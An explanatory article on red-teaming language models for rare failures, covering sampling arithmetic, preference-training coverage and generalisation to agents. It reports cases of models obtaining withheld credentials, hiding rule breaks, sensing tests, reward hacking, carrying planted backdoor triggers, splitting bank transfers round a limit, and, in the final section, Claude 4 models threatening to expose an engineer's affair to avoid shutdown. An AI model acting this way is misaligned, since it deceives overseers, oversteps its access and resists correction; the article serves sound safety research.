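# Red-teaming language models for rare behaviours: what a sample of prompts can cover

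## Red-teaming as sampling, and why rare behaviours matter

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. With a language model, a tester usually writes a prompt, reads the response, and records anything the developer would not want a user to receive, such as instructions for a weapon or a false report that a task is finished. A US executive order of 2023 defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote that definition and describe three ways to produce prompts: people write them by hand, a program or another model generates them, or people write a first batch and a program generates more from it.

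Ahmad and colleagues also list what OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hopes to get from outside testers: new risks, ways round existing safeguards, expert knowledge and an independent opinion. The list does not include an estimate of how often failures happen. This hardly matters when a tester finds a failure, since one weapon recipe proves that the model can produce it. But when a tester finds none, the value of that result depends on questions about sampling, namely what the tester tried, how many times, and how rare a failure would have to be to go undetected.

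### Two draws

A language model has no fixed answer to a prompt. It builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response. So a model defines, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses, and the same request can bring a refusal on Monday and a recipe on Tuesday. (An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the likeliest token, a setting that engineers call greedy decoding.)

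To test such a model, the tester therefore first draws a prompt from a population of prompts, the prompt distribution, and then draws a response from the model's distribution for that prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that safety researchers have worked mostly on the first draw. They collect diverse or hostile prompts and then take one or a few responses to each.

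Someone or something then has to decide whether the response counts as a failure. This is the judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model with instructions. Once the tester has fixed a judge, each prompt has an elicitation probability, a term from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It is the chance that one sampled response to that prompt shows the behaviour in question. Write x for the prompt, o for a response, and B(o) = 1 when the judge finds the behaviour in o. Then

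p(x) = P[B(o) = 1], with o drawn from the model's responses to x.

The failure rate is the average of the elicitation probability p(x) over the prompt distribution. If p(x) is 0.02 for half the prompts and zero for the other half, the failure rate is 0.01.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured failure rate describes the model together with the way of eliciting responses, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling protocol, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the failure rate. The claim that a model fails once in a million conversations is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the conversations and the judge.

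### Three kinds of rarity

An average failure rate over prompts also doesn't show which prompts cause the failures, so two models with the same rate of one in a million can need quite different tests.

In the simplest case, the prompt is common and the bad response is rare. Angell and colleagues gave 313 openly harmful requests, without any trick wording, to five small open models that had already gone through safety training. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Most of Llama's 74% is real unless the judge that labelled the answers raised false alarms much more often on Llama's answers than on Olmo's. One false alarm per 10,000 responses would be enough to flag 63% of the requests without any real failures,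 but at that rate the judge would also have flagged far more than 17.9% of the requests to Olmo. These results are weak evidence about larger commercial systems, but Jones and colleagues also found many prompts with small, nonzero elicitation probabilities when they tested Anthropic's Claude models.

Conversely, a rare prompt can produce the bad response every time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models tasks on a computer that showed a login screen, but supplied no password. All the production Claude models it tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in 100% of runs. Few users are likely to put a model in that position, so the behaviour adds little to the failure rate in ordinary use. A single run would expose it, but only if a tester thought to include a login screen without supplying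 a password.

A concealed trigger is harder to find. Someone can plant examples in the training data so that the model behaves well unless an arbitrary string of characters appears in the prompt. A prompt containing that string is rare but has a high elicitation probability. A tester who knows what the model is for can think to try a login screen, but can't work out the string that way. Ordinary users will almost never trigger the behaviour, but the person who planted it can do so at will, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the danger.

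A trigger can be any feature that separates tests from real use, not just a string, and some evidence suggests that models register such features. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for the system card it published in April 2026. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, it found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested, without writing this down. This is not evidence of a planted trigger, and Anthropic judged the rate low enough, alongside its other evidence, to leave it with a reasonably full picture of the model's behaviour. But it does mean that a model's behaviour could depend on whether a prompt looks like a test. If it did, adding more prompts that are recognisable as tests in the same way would not help.

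These distinctions affect how a tester should divide a fixed number of responses among prompts. Suppose a tester samples 1,000 responses from each of 1,000 prompts, a million in total. If every prompt in the population has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the tester has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If instead one prompt in a million fails every time and the others never fail, the overall failure rate is the same, but the chance drops to 0.1% because the tester tried only 1,000 different prompts. Sampling one response from each of a million different prompts would give a 63% chance in both situations, though neither plan can find a trigger that is absent from the population.

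### The arithmetic of scale

The percentages come from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the chance of at least one failure in n draws if each draw fails independently with probability p. The expected number of failures is np. With a failure rate of one in a million and a million queries a day, the expected number is one failure a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have more than one failure and about 37% have none. Angell and colleagues conflate the two quantities in a footnote. They are nearly equal when np is far below one, as in a small test, but the gap widens as np grows.

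| Prompts drawn, one response each | Expected failures at one in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 2,500,000,000 | 2,500 | practically 100% |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests that Kaur takes as her running example. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, according to Jones and colleagues. The last row represents a day of ChatGPT use, which exceeded 2.5 billion messages by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an article on the study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*. Traffic has probably grown since, because OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI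 says has more than 1 billion active users*. At this volume, a developer whose 1,000-prompt test had a 99.9% chance of finding no failures could face thousands of failures a day.

A failure rate of one in a million is realistic. Versions of Claude Mythos Preview that preceded the final one sometimes broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and Anthropic warned that the rate could be higher in other settings. Many failures are more common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured one, which they call calculator hacking, at 35.2 per 100,000 in real ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.4. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how training scores its work. Even at 35.2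 per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts from real traffic would have had only about a 30% chance of turning it up.

All of this assumes that the tester draws prompts at random from ordinary use, but red-teamers search for prompts with high elicitation probabilities. A good attack can turn a one-in-a-million failure into one that happens half the time. The share of successful attacks therefore doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use, and a failed search is hard to convert into any rate at all.

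### Training as another sample

Sampling partly shapes the behaviour under test. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, and usually on examples of good answers. They then apply preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour responses that people, or a stand-in for them, prefer. The model before this step is called the reference model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.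 Both methods use only some of the possible prompts and responses. A response that appears in no comparison and is never sampled from the model during training is never evaluated, so its probability afterwards depends on how training on other responses generalises.

Theorists use two ideas, support and coverage, to describe the reach of the data. The support of a distribution is the set of prompts or responses to which it gives non-zero probability. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses support to separate the two methods: RLHF keeps the trained model inside the reference model's support, whereas DPO can yield a model that produces responses outside it. Support alone is a coarse measure for real language models, because they give almost any string some tiny probability. Training coverage is a finer measure, which uses a ratio of probabilities to express how well the preference data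 represent the responses that the trained model may give. If the reference model would produce a response once in a million tries and the trained model produces it once in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, and data gathered from the reference model will rarely contain the response. Coverage is good when the ratio stays below some modest bound everywhere. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), even good coverage does not guarantee that DPO reaches the best model.

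An evaluation's test coverage is how much of the relevant prompts and responses the tester has a real chance of sampling. For a test on representative conversations, Williams and colleagues separate the problem of drawing enough conversations from the problem of making the audit sensitive enough to notice a failure in the sample.

Training and testing both depend on samples, so it matters whether they miss the same situations. Suppose that, of all dangerous situations, training leaves a tenth poorly constrained and testing misses a tenth. If the gaps are unrelated, one situation in a hundred falls into both. If they coincide, one in ten does, and a clean test result then provides the least evidence about the situations where the model is least reliable.

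Training and testing are likely to share some gaps, because developers train on the attacks that red-teamers find. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that the testers' output therefore determines what a defence can learn. An attack that nobody imagined is missing from both. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview appear to be an example. Some of them searched a computer's memory for credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic had seen only loosely similar behaviour in training, and its automated audits struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the behaviour arose. The company put those versions into internal use without knowing how risky they were.

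The overlap is only partial, though, and developers work to reduce it. Anthropic says that its alignment tests for the 5.1 models avoid the tooling, prompts and detailed scenarios it uses in training, except where it marks otherwise. Training had also included the login screen situation. Some training tasks had shown the model a login page without a password and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic had tested such tasks for loopholes before using them, but with older models that were too weak to find some of the tricks.

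## Where preference training constrains a model's responses

In RLHF, developers want a model that earns high reward without moving far from the reference model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. Training searches for the model π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

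The first term is the average reward over the training prompts and the model's own responses. The second penalises drift from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point.

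This problem has an exact solution, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive from older models of human choice:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Zeng and colleagues note that an exact calculation requires knowing every possible response. Nobody can list everything a language model might write, so developers approximate the solution by sampling.

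### Suppression without removal

Because an exponential is never zero, the best model gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, as long as the reward is finite. That probability depends on β and on the range of the rewards.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. For some prompt, the reference model gives a dangerous response 1% of the time. The reward model scores that response 0 and every other response 1. The dangerous response keeps its weight of 0.01, since exp(0) = 1, while the total weight of the others rises from 0.99 to 0.99 × exp(10), or about 21,800. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the dangerous response a probability of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 2.2 million.

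That is a large improvement, but training can do no better in this example, which assumes that the reward model scores every response correctly and that training reaches the exact optimum. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages were prompts of this kind, the dangerous response would still appear about once a day. Lowering β to 0.05 would cut the probability to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, but a weaker penalty also gives the model more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

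### Responses that training never samples

Real training may not get that far, because the model learns only from sampled responses. On-policy training uses responses sampled from the current model, called rollouts. REINFORCE, the simplest on-policy algorithm, makes responses that score above average more probable and those that score below average less probable.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain how training affects rare failures. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only if the model produces that response during training. Otherwise, its probability can fall indirectly, either because other responses gain probability and the total must be one, or because training lowers the probability of similar responses and the change generalises.

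If a response to a prompt has a probability of one in ten million, the chance that a million rollouts all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 90%. This assumes that all the rollouts use that prompt, and the chance of a miss is higher if they are spread over many. Raising the probability of sampled responses does lower the probability of unsampled ones, but by roughly the same factor whether or not they are harmful, so it is a poor substitute for sampling the response. The model can learn that one unsampled response is worse than another only by generalising through the parameters that responses share.

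Additional rollouts do less to suppress a bad response as it becomes rarer. In a simplified model where each response has its own adjustable score, the average update lowers a bad response's score in proportion to its probability. The number of updates needed to halve that probability is therefore roughly inversely proportional to it. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about a hundred times as many updates as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

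Zhao and colleagues saw this slowdown in a toy experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", limited its output to two tokens, and counted a response as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the responses were so short, they could calculate the exact total probability of a bad one without sampling. Two standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly early in training, then made little further progress.

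A model can also forget what it learned about a failure. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learned the video game Pong while receiving penalties for certain catastrophic actions. The rate of catastrophes settled at a low level above zero. In one agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on other data. Those agents were much simpler than a language model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But it suggests that a failure made improbable during training may not stay improbable once it stops appearing in the samples.

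Failures can have little effect on what a model learns even when training samples them. *TAP* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent can either act on a request at once or first check whether it is safe. Acting at once is quicker and usually harmless, but causes harm in the roughly 10% of episodes with a hidden risk. Harmful episodes carried only 2% to 10% of the weight in the training objective. As training went on, the agents checked less often and became less safe, because acting at once earned more reward on average. More samples of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the objective would still have averaged over them.

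Training can also make good responses rare. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many tries a model needs, on average, to produce one of the best responses. In one constructed case, the starting model needs at most six. REINFORCE then makes the best response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, so further learning almost stops. This happens even if the algorithm is given the exact direction of improvement. It also happens at any strength of the KL penalty, which pulls the model back appreciably only after most of the decline has happened. This is a worst case built for a proof, with one prompt and hand-picked rewards. But if the response that became rare were the careful one, on-policy training would have almost no examples from which to recover it.

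Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest trained model mitigates the collapse. Resetting also allows stronger suppression, because each round multiplies the odds again. At β = 0.1, one round can reduce the odds of a bad response by a factor of exp(10), and three complete rounds can reduce them by a factor of exp(30). Three rounds can also increase the odds of a response by the same factor if the reward model wrongly favours it.

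These limits apply to situations as well as responses. An agent's situation includes everything that has happened in the session so far. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a local procedure that changes behaviour in situations the current model reaches. This helps preserve abilities the model already has, but a model that never encounters a certain kind of trouble during training receives no direct feedback on how it would behave in it.

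### A response missing from the comparisons

DPO usually works from a fixed set of comparisons. Its inventors turned the RLHF solution round to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

They also assumed the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which people prefer one response to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For each comparison between a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, DPO therefore minimises

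−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Only the two compared responses appear in this expression. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison, in which someone preferred A to B. With β = 0.1, the loss is as follows.

| Model | A, preferred | B, rejected | C, never compared | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
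| First candidate | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.585 |
| Second candidate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.585 |

Both candidates make A ten times as likely as B, so DPO assigns them the same loss. But the second candidate gives C 89% of the time, and nobody has judged C. The loss would be the same whether or not C was dangerous.

This example adapts one by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. In their version, the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero. DPO can still give C a probability of 0.9, but RLHF can't, because its solution multiplies the reference probability by another factor, which leaves C at zero. They prove that every solution PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO also has solutions PPO cannot find.

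With 0.01 in place of zero, as in the table, the protection is only partial. RLHF would arrive at the second candidate only if its reward model scored C about 0.61 above A, which would be a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. The data don't rule out that error, because the reward model was trained on the same comparison between A and B.

Training does not necessarily reach every bad outcome that its loss function permits. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that minimises the DPO loss can behave arbitrarily on responses outside the data, but that a single training step does not directly update those responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for good responses: DPO has no signal to promote one that the comparisons leave out. On this account,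 C should stay roughly as likely as it was under the reference model, which is still a problem if C is dangerous and the reference model already gives it too often.

In practice, C's probability can change indirectly. If each response again has its own score, and training raises A's score and lowers B's by equal amounts, C falls from 0.01 in the table's reference model to about 0.006 by the time A is ten times as likely as B. If the reference model had instead strongly favoured the rejected response, with 0.09 on A and 0.90 on B, B would at first lose probability faster than A gained it, and C would rise to about 0.017 by the time A was as likely as B. Both shifts are small. Shared parameters can cause other shifts. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, unrelated responses barely changed, while a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became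 noticeably more likely.

Xu and colleagues also tested DPO on a problem small enough to inspect completely, with eight prompts and eight responses. They used small neural networks and left many prompt-response combinations out of the preference data. DPO raised the probability of some of the missing responses above the reference level, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The separately trained reward model also overrated missing responses, but the KL penalty helped PPO keep their probabilities low. A response that starts at 0.11 is not rare, so the test shows that the effect exists but not how large it would be for a response that starts at one in a million.

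### Global and local coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* turns the contrast between the two methods into general conditions on training coverage. Global coverage requires a number C such that

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every model π that training might produce, every prompt in the distribution and every response. The requirement is severe. If the possible models include ones that always give the same response, C must be at least as large as the number of responses. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows some 16 billion different responses of just two tokens. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* accordingly calls uniform coverage of all prompts and responses extremely hard to satisfy in practice.

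Local coverage requires the same inequality only for models within some fixed KL divergence of the reference model. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that this weaker condition is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores stay between fixed limits −R and R. The KL divergence of the RLHF solution is then at most 2R/β. The paper also proves that local coverage is not enough for DPO. If the reference model gives some response zero probability, a model can match the true rewards closely on the data and still put probability on that response, which makes its KL divergence infinite and its value J minus infinity. RLHF avoids this because it measures drift from the reference model on fresh samples from the model in training, whereas DPO measures it only on the responses in its data.

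The guarantee for RLHF limits the shortfall from the best achievable J to a multiple of C times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error, so it weakens as C grows. If the mean squared error is 0.0001 and C is 10,000, that product is 100, which is useless as a limit when rewards run from 0 to 1.

C can be very large even when training has hardly changed the model. According to the paper, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can be as large as exp(KL/π(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of the response. If the KL divergence is 0.1 and the trained model gives a response 1% of the time, the ratio can reach exp(0.1/0.01) = exp(10), or about 22,000. The reference model may have given that response only once in 2.2 million tries.

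The reason is that KL divergence is an average over the trained model's responses. Making a response 22,000 times more likely gives it a log ratio of about 10, but if the trained model produces it 1% of the time, it adds only about 0.1 to the average. A mistaken reward model can cause this change, which is the reverse of the earlier suppression example. If it gives one rare response a score of 1 and everything else 0, then with β = 0.1 the RLHF solution raises that response's probability from one in 2.2 million to about 1%.

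Actual divergences can be much larger than 0.1. In a summarisation experiment from *The Importance of Online Data*, two DPO-trained models ended at KL divergences of about 45 and 69. A developer therefore can't infer from a modest KL figure that every rare response has stayed rare.

Other measures of coverage can also hide the problem. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) defines a coefficient equal to the square root of the average density ratio over the trained model's responses. In the example just given, this coefficient is only about 15, whereas the largest density ratio, about 22,000, shows how much more likely the rare response has become.

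### Generalisation, fresh samples and pessimism

The most obvious reply to these results is that language models don't treat responses as unrelated items. A model uses the same parameters for every response, so what it learns about one carries over to others, and may carry over well. *The Importance of Online Data* tests this with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, and a true reward that depends linearly on those features. The data contain 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which don't include the best one. Both DPO and an on-policy method raised the probability of the best response, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. Both methods could generalize to a response missing from the data because all the responses were described by the same features.

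A companion test removed the shared description. It used 500 responses with random rewards, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO now raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though it had no information about which of those responses were good. The difference between the tests therefore comes from generalisation, and a developer can't assume that generalisation favours safety. A refusal and a disguised weapon recipe may share many surface features. The theory can't predict how a large language model relates the two, so researchers have to measure how trained models behave outside their training data.

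A second reply is to keep sampling from the model as it changes. The version that takes the fewest resources, also from *The Importance of Online Data*, adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. In the summarisation experiment, this lowered the KL divergence from about 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger, and judges preferred the resulting summaries more often. The penalty reduces drift but adds no information about which responses are bad.

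Preference training can need fewer comparisons if it collects new ones as the model improves. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that samples new pairs from the current model in each round and has someone label them. A large enough first batch moves the model towards the target, and the improved model then produces more informative pairs, which speeds up later progress. To reach an error ε, this method needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε), while any method restricted to samples from the original model needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, the two factors are about 5 and 10,000. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the model has a simple mathematical form that can represent the target exactly. Each batch must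 also exceed a threshold that depends on coverage, so the first round can still need many comparisons if the starting model is poor.

On-policy sampling trains a model mostly on the responses it gives often. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses to learn from. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second language model to produce low-reward responses that the main model might plausibly give, then use those responses to lower the probability that the main model gives them. In the experiment with two-token outputs, this reduced the total probability of a bad response far below the level at which the standard algorithms stalled, with almost no loss of average reward.

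In larger tests, on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, the method gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad responses than standard training did. Those models are tiny by current standards, and their responses were at most 100 tokens long. Zhao and colleagues also counted a response as bad only when the reward model scored it below a threshold, so the tests missed any harmful response that scored higher. They acknowledge that if the main model is well trained and seldom misbehaves, the second model has few examples to learn from. The rarity that makes bad responses hard to find by sampling therefore also makes the second model harder to train, and this problem is likely to be worst for the models that developers most want to check.

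A third approach is to distrust whatever the data don't cover, which theorists call pessimism. If response A has a slightly higher estimated reward than response B, but the estimate for A rests on far less evidence, a pessimistic method chooses B. As *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises, the data then have to cover only one good model, against which the result is compared, instead of every model that training might produce.

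Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the idea to DPO. They split the preference data into parts and train one model on each. They then adjust the models' probabilities to a common scale, take the lowest one for each response, and rescale the results to add up to one. If one model has drifted towards an unseen response and another has not, the method uses the second model's low probability. The method consistently beat ordinary DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, the formal guarantee holds only in a tabular setting, which treats each combination of prompt and response as a separate entry with nothing shared between them.

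Pessimism is most useful when training would otherwise promote a response without good evidence. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studies tasks where actions have uncertain consequences and finds that a method that takes its estimates at face value can fail when β is small and many actions are rare in the data, while a pessimistic method does not. But a dangerous response may have been slightly too likely from the start. If none of the models in an ensemble has learned anything about it, they may all leave it near its reference probability, and taking the lowest of their nearly equal values changes little.

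*The Importance of Online Data* proves that global coverage is sufficient for DPO, assuming that the rewards implied by the trained model match the true rewards on average over the data. A later paper, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, weakens this result by challenging the assumption. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so it may be unable to represent the true rewards.

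The paper's counterexample has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a third of the time. The model has a single parameter θ, and the three probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ. With β = 2 and only those comparisons, θ settles at 0.5. The probability of the best response drops from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. This happens even though coverage is perfect, and unlimited data with the same mix of comparisons would not prevent it.

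Large language models are far more flexible than a model with one parameter, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee. The same paper also questions the earlier proof that global coverage is necessary. That proof shows that a bad model can fit the data closely, but the later paper says it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce that model. The safest reading is that poor coverage removes a guarantee but doesn't show that a particular model has gone wrong.

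### Average reward and rare harm

The theorems also rest on assumptions that matter for red-teaming. Most treat a whole response as one choice, assume that human preferences follow a single underlying reward, and bound that reward. They also usually assume that the trained model is evaluated on the same prompt distribution it was trained on. Tang and colleagues make this last assumption visible by splitting their coverage coefficient into one part for changes in the prompts and another for changes in the model's responses. Good coverage of responses to training prompts gives no guarantee about prompts that had no chance of being drawn in training.

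The guarantees concern average reward. If a theorem ensures that a model comes within 0.01 of the best possible average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model could still give a response worth 0 instead of 1 in one of every hundred conversations. Ruling out such a response at a rate of one in a million from the average alone would require a guarantee tighter than 0.000001.

A developer could try to fix this by giving catastrophic responses a very large negative reward, so that even rare ones substantially lower the average. But the reward model would have to correctly score a kind of catastrophe that may be missing from its data. A wider range of rewards also raises the limit of 2R/β on the KL divergence, and local coverage was sufficient for RLHF because of that limit. Pessimistic methods need only the weaker condition, coverage of one good model, but a dataset can meet it without containing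 any examples of the responses that a good model avoids.

*The Importance of Online Data* cautions that its method may not address toxic behaviour or hallucinations (confident false statements). Its theorems can identify responses for which the data provide no guarantee, but finding out whether a given model has learned to avoid those responses anyway requires experiments.

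## How trained behaviour carries over to unfamiliar prompts and repeated sampling

Researchers train a model on one kind of situation and test it on another to find out whether it behaves well in situations its safety training did not cover.

In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the term mismatched generalisation for one way safety training fails to carry over. A model learns its skills from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so some skills work on inputs where the safety training doesn't. One of their examples is a harmful request written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Models of the time had learned Base64 from their training text, but had probably met few such requests in safety training.

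The range of inputs has widened since then. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay in which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because models increasingly work in environments unlike those they were trained in. The biggest such change so far is the move from chatbots to agents, which can use tools to search files, send email or spend money.

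### From conversation to action

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two open models the same requests with and without a payment tool. The simulated bank in the study allowed no transfer above $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking these rules without the tool, but with it, the model broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, a model without tools declined to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool.

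A clean result in conversation was therefore a poor guide to what Llama would do. The evidence from the second model, Mistral 7B, is less clear. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but its results show that Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases. The cause of the failures is also unclear. Llama broke the rules in 63% of plain requests but only 12% of requests framed as emergencies, which is hard to explain if pressure to help was the main cause. Some failures may have been simple mistakes in applying the limit.

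Many dangerous situations for an agent begin with a legitimate request. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the results of its tool calls. In one task, the user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible. Refusing would not help, but a safe agent should work out that important files must stay. All 19 open-weight models Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, because they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. At least the four models in his main experiments had already received safety training from their developers, so learning to refuse harmful requests apparently does not teach a model to check before it acts on ordinary ones.

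Plaut then used DPO to train those four models for safety on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, where safety improved dramatically. When he trained the safer models further, only for helpfulness, they kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against models trained for helpfulness alone. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1 and safety training alone gave 2, training for safety and then for helpfulness would give 1.84. Part of this persistence may come from DPO itself, because it discourages drift from the reference model, which in the second round was the model already trained for safety.

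So agents can learn caution when their training includes tasks that call for it. But the held-out tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of tools or dangers. Plaut also found that models can fail to learn a strategy that their training data covers. His data included responses that were both safe and helpful, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models didn't adopt this strategy even when trained on both goals at once. As they became safer, they became less helpful, roughly in proportion.

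Tools also expose an agent to threats from outside the conversation, such as text in a web page or file intended to redirect it. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to compare training only on threats in users' requests with training that also included malicious tool output. Models trained only on threats in users' requests improved substantially on one test of malicious tool output, but still failed to reject some of it. Models trained on both kinds of threat did best.

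The gap remains in more recent systems. *AgentBoundary* (2026) used 2,787 families of tasks to test whether agents finish authorised work and also avoid covert harm, which may not be apparent from the request. No system did both reliably. An add-on that the paper calls a Thought aligner raised the rate of completed work in all ten configurations tested, but agents became worse at blocking covert harm in two of them.

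### Which training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of why safety training failed to carry over to agents. It investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

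Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for this behaviour, after considering whether training had accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat. They suggest that where safety training gave too little guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about AIs that turn on people.

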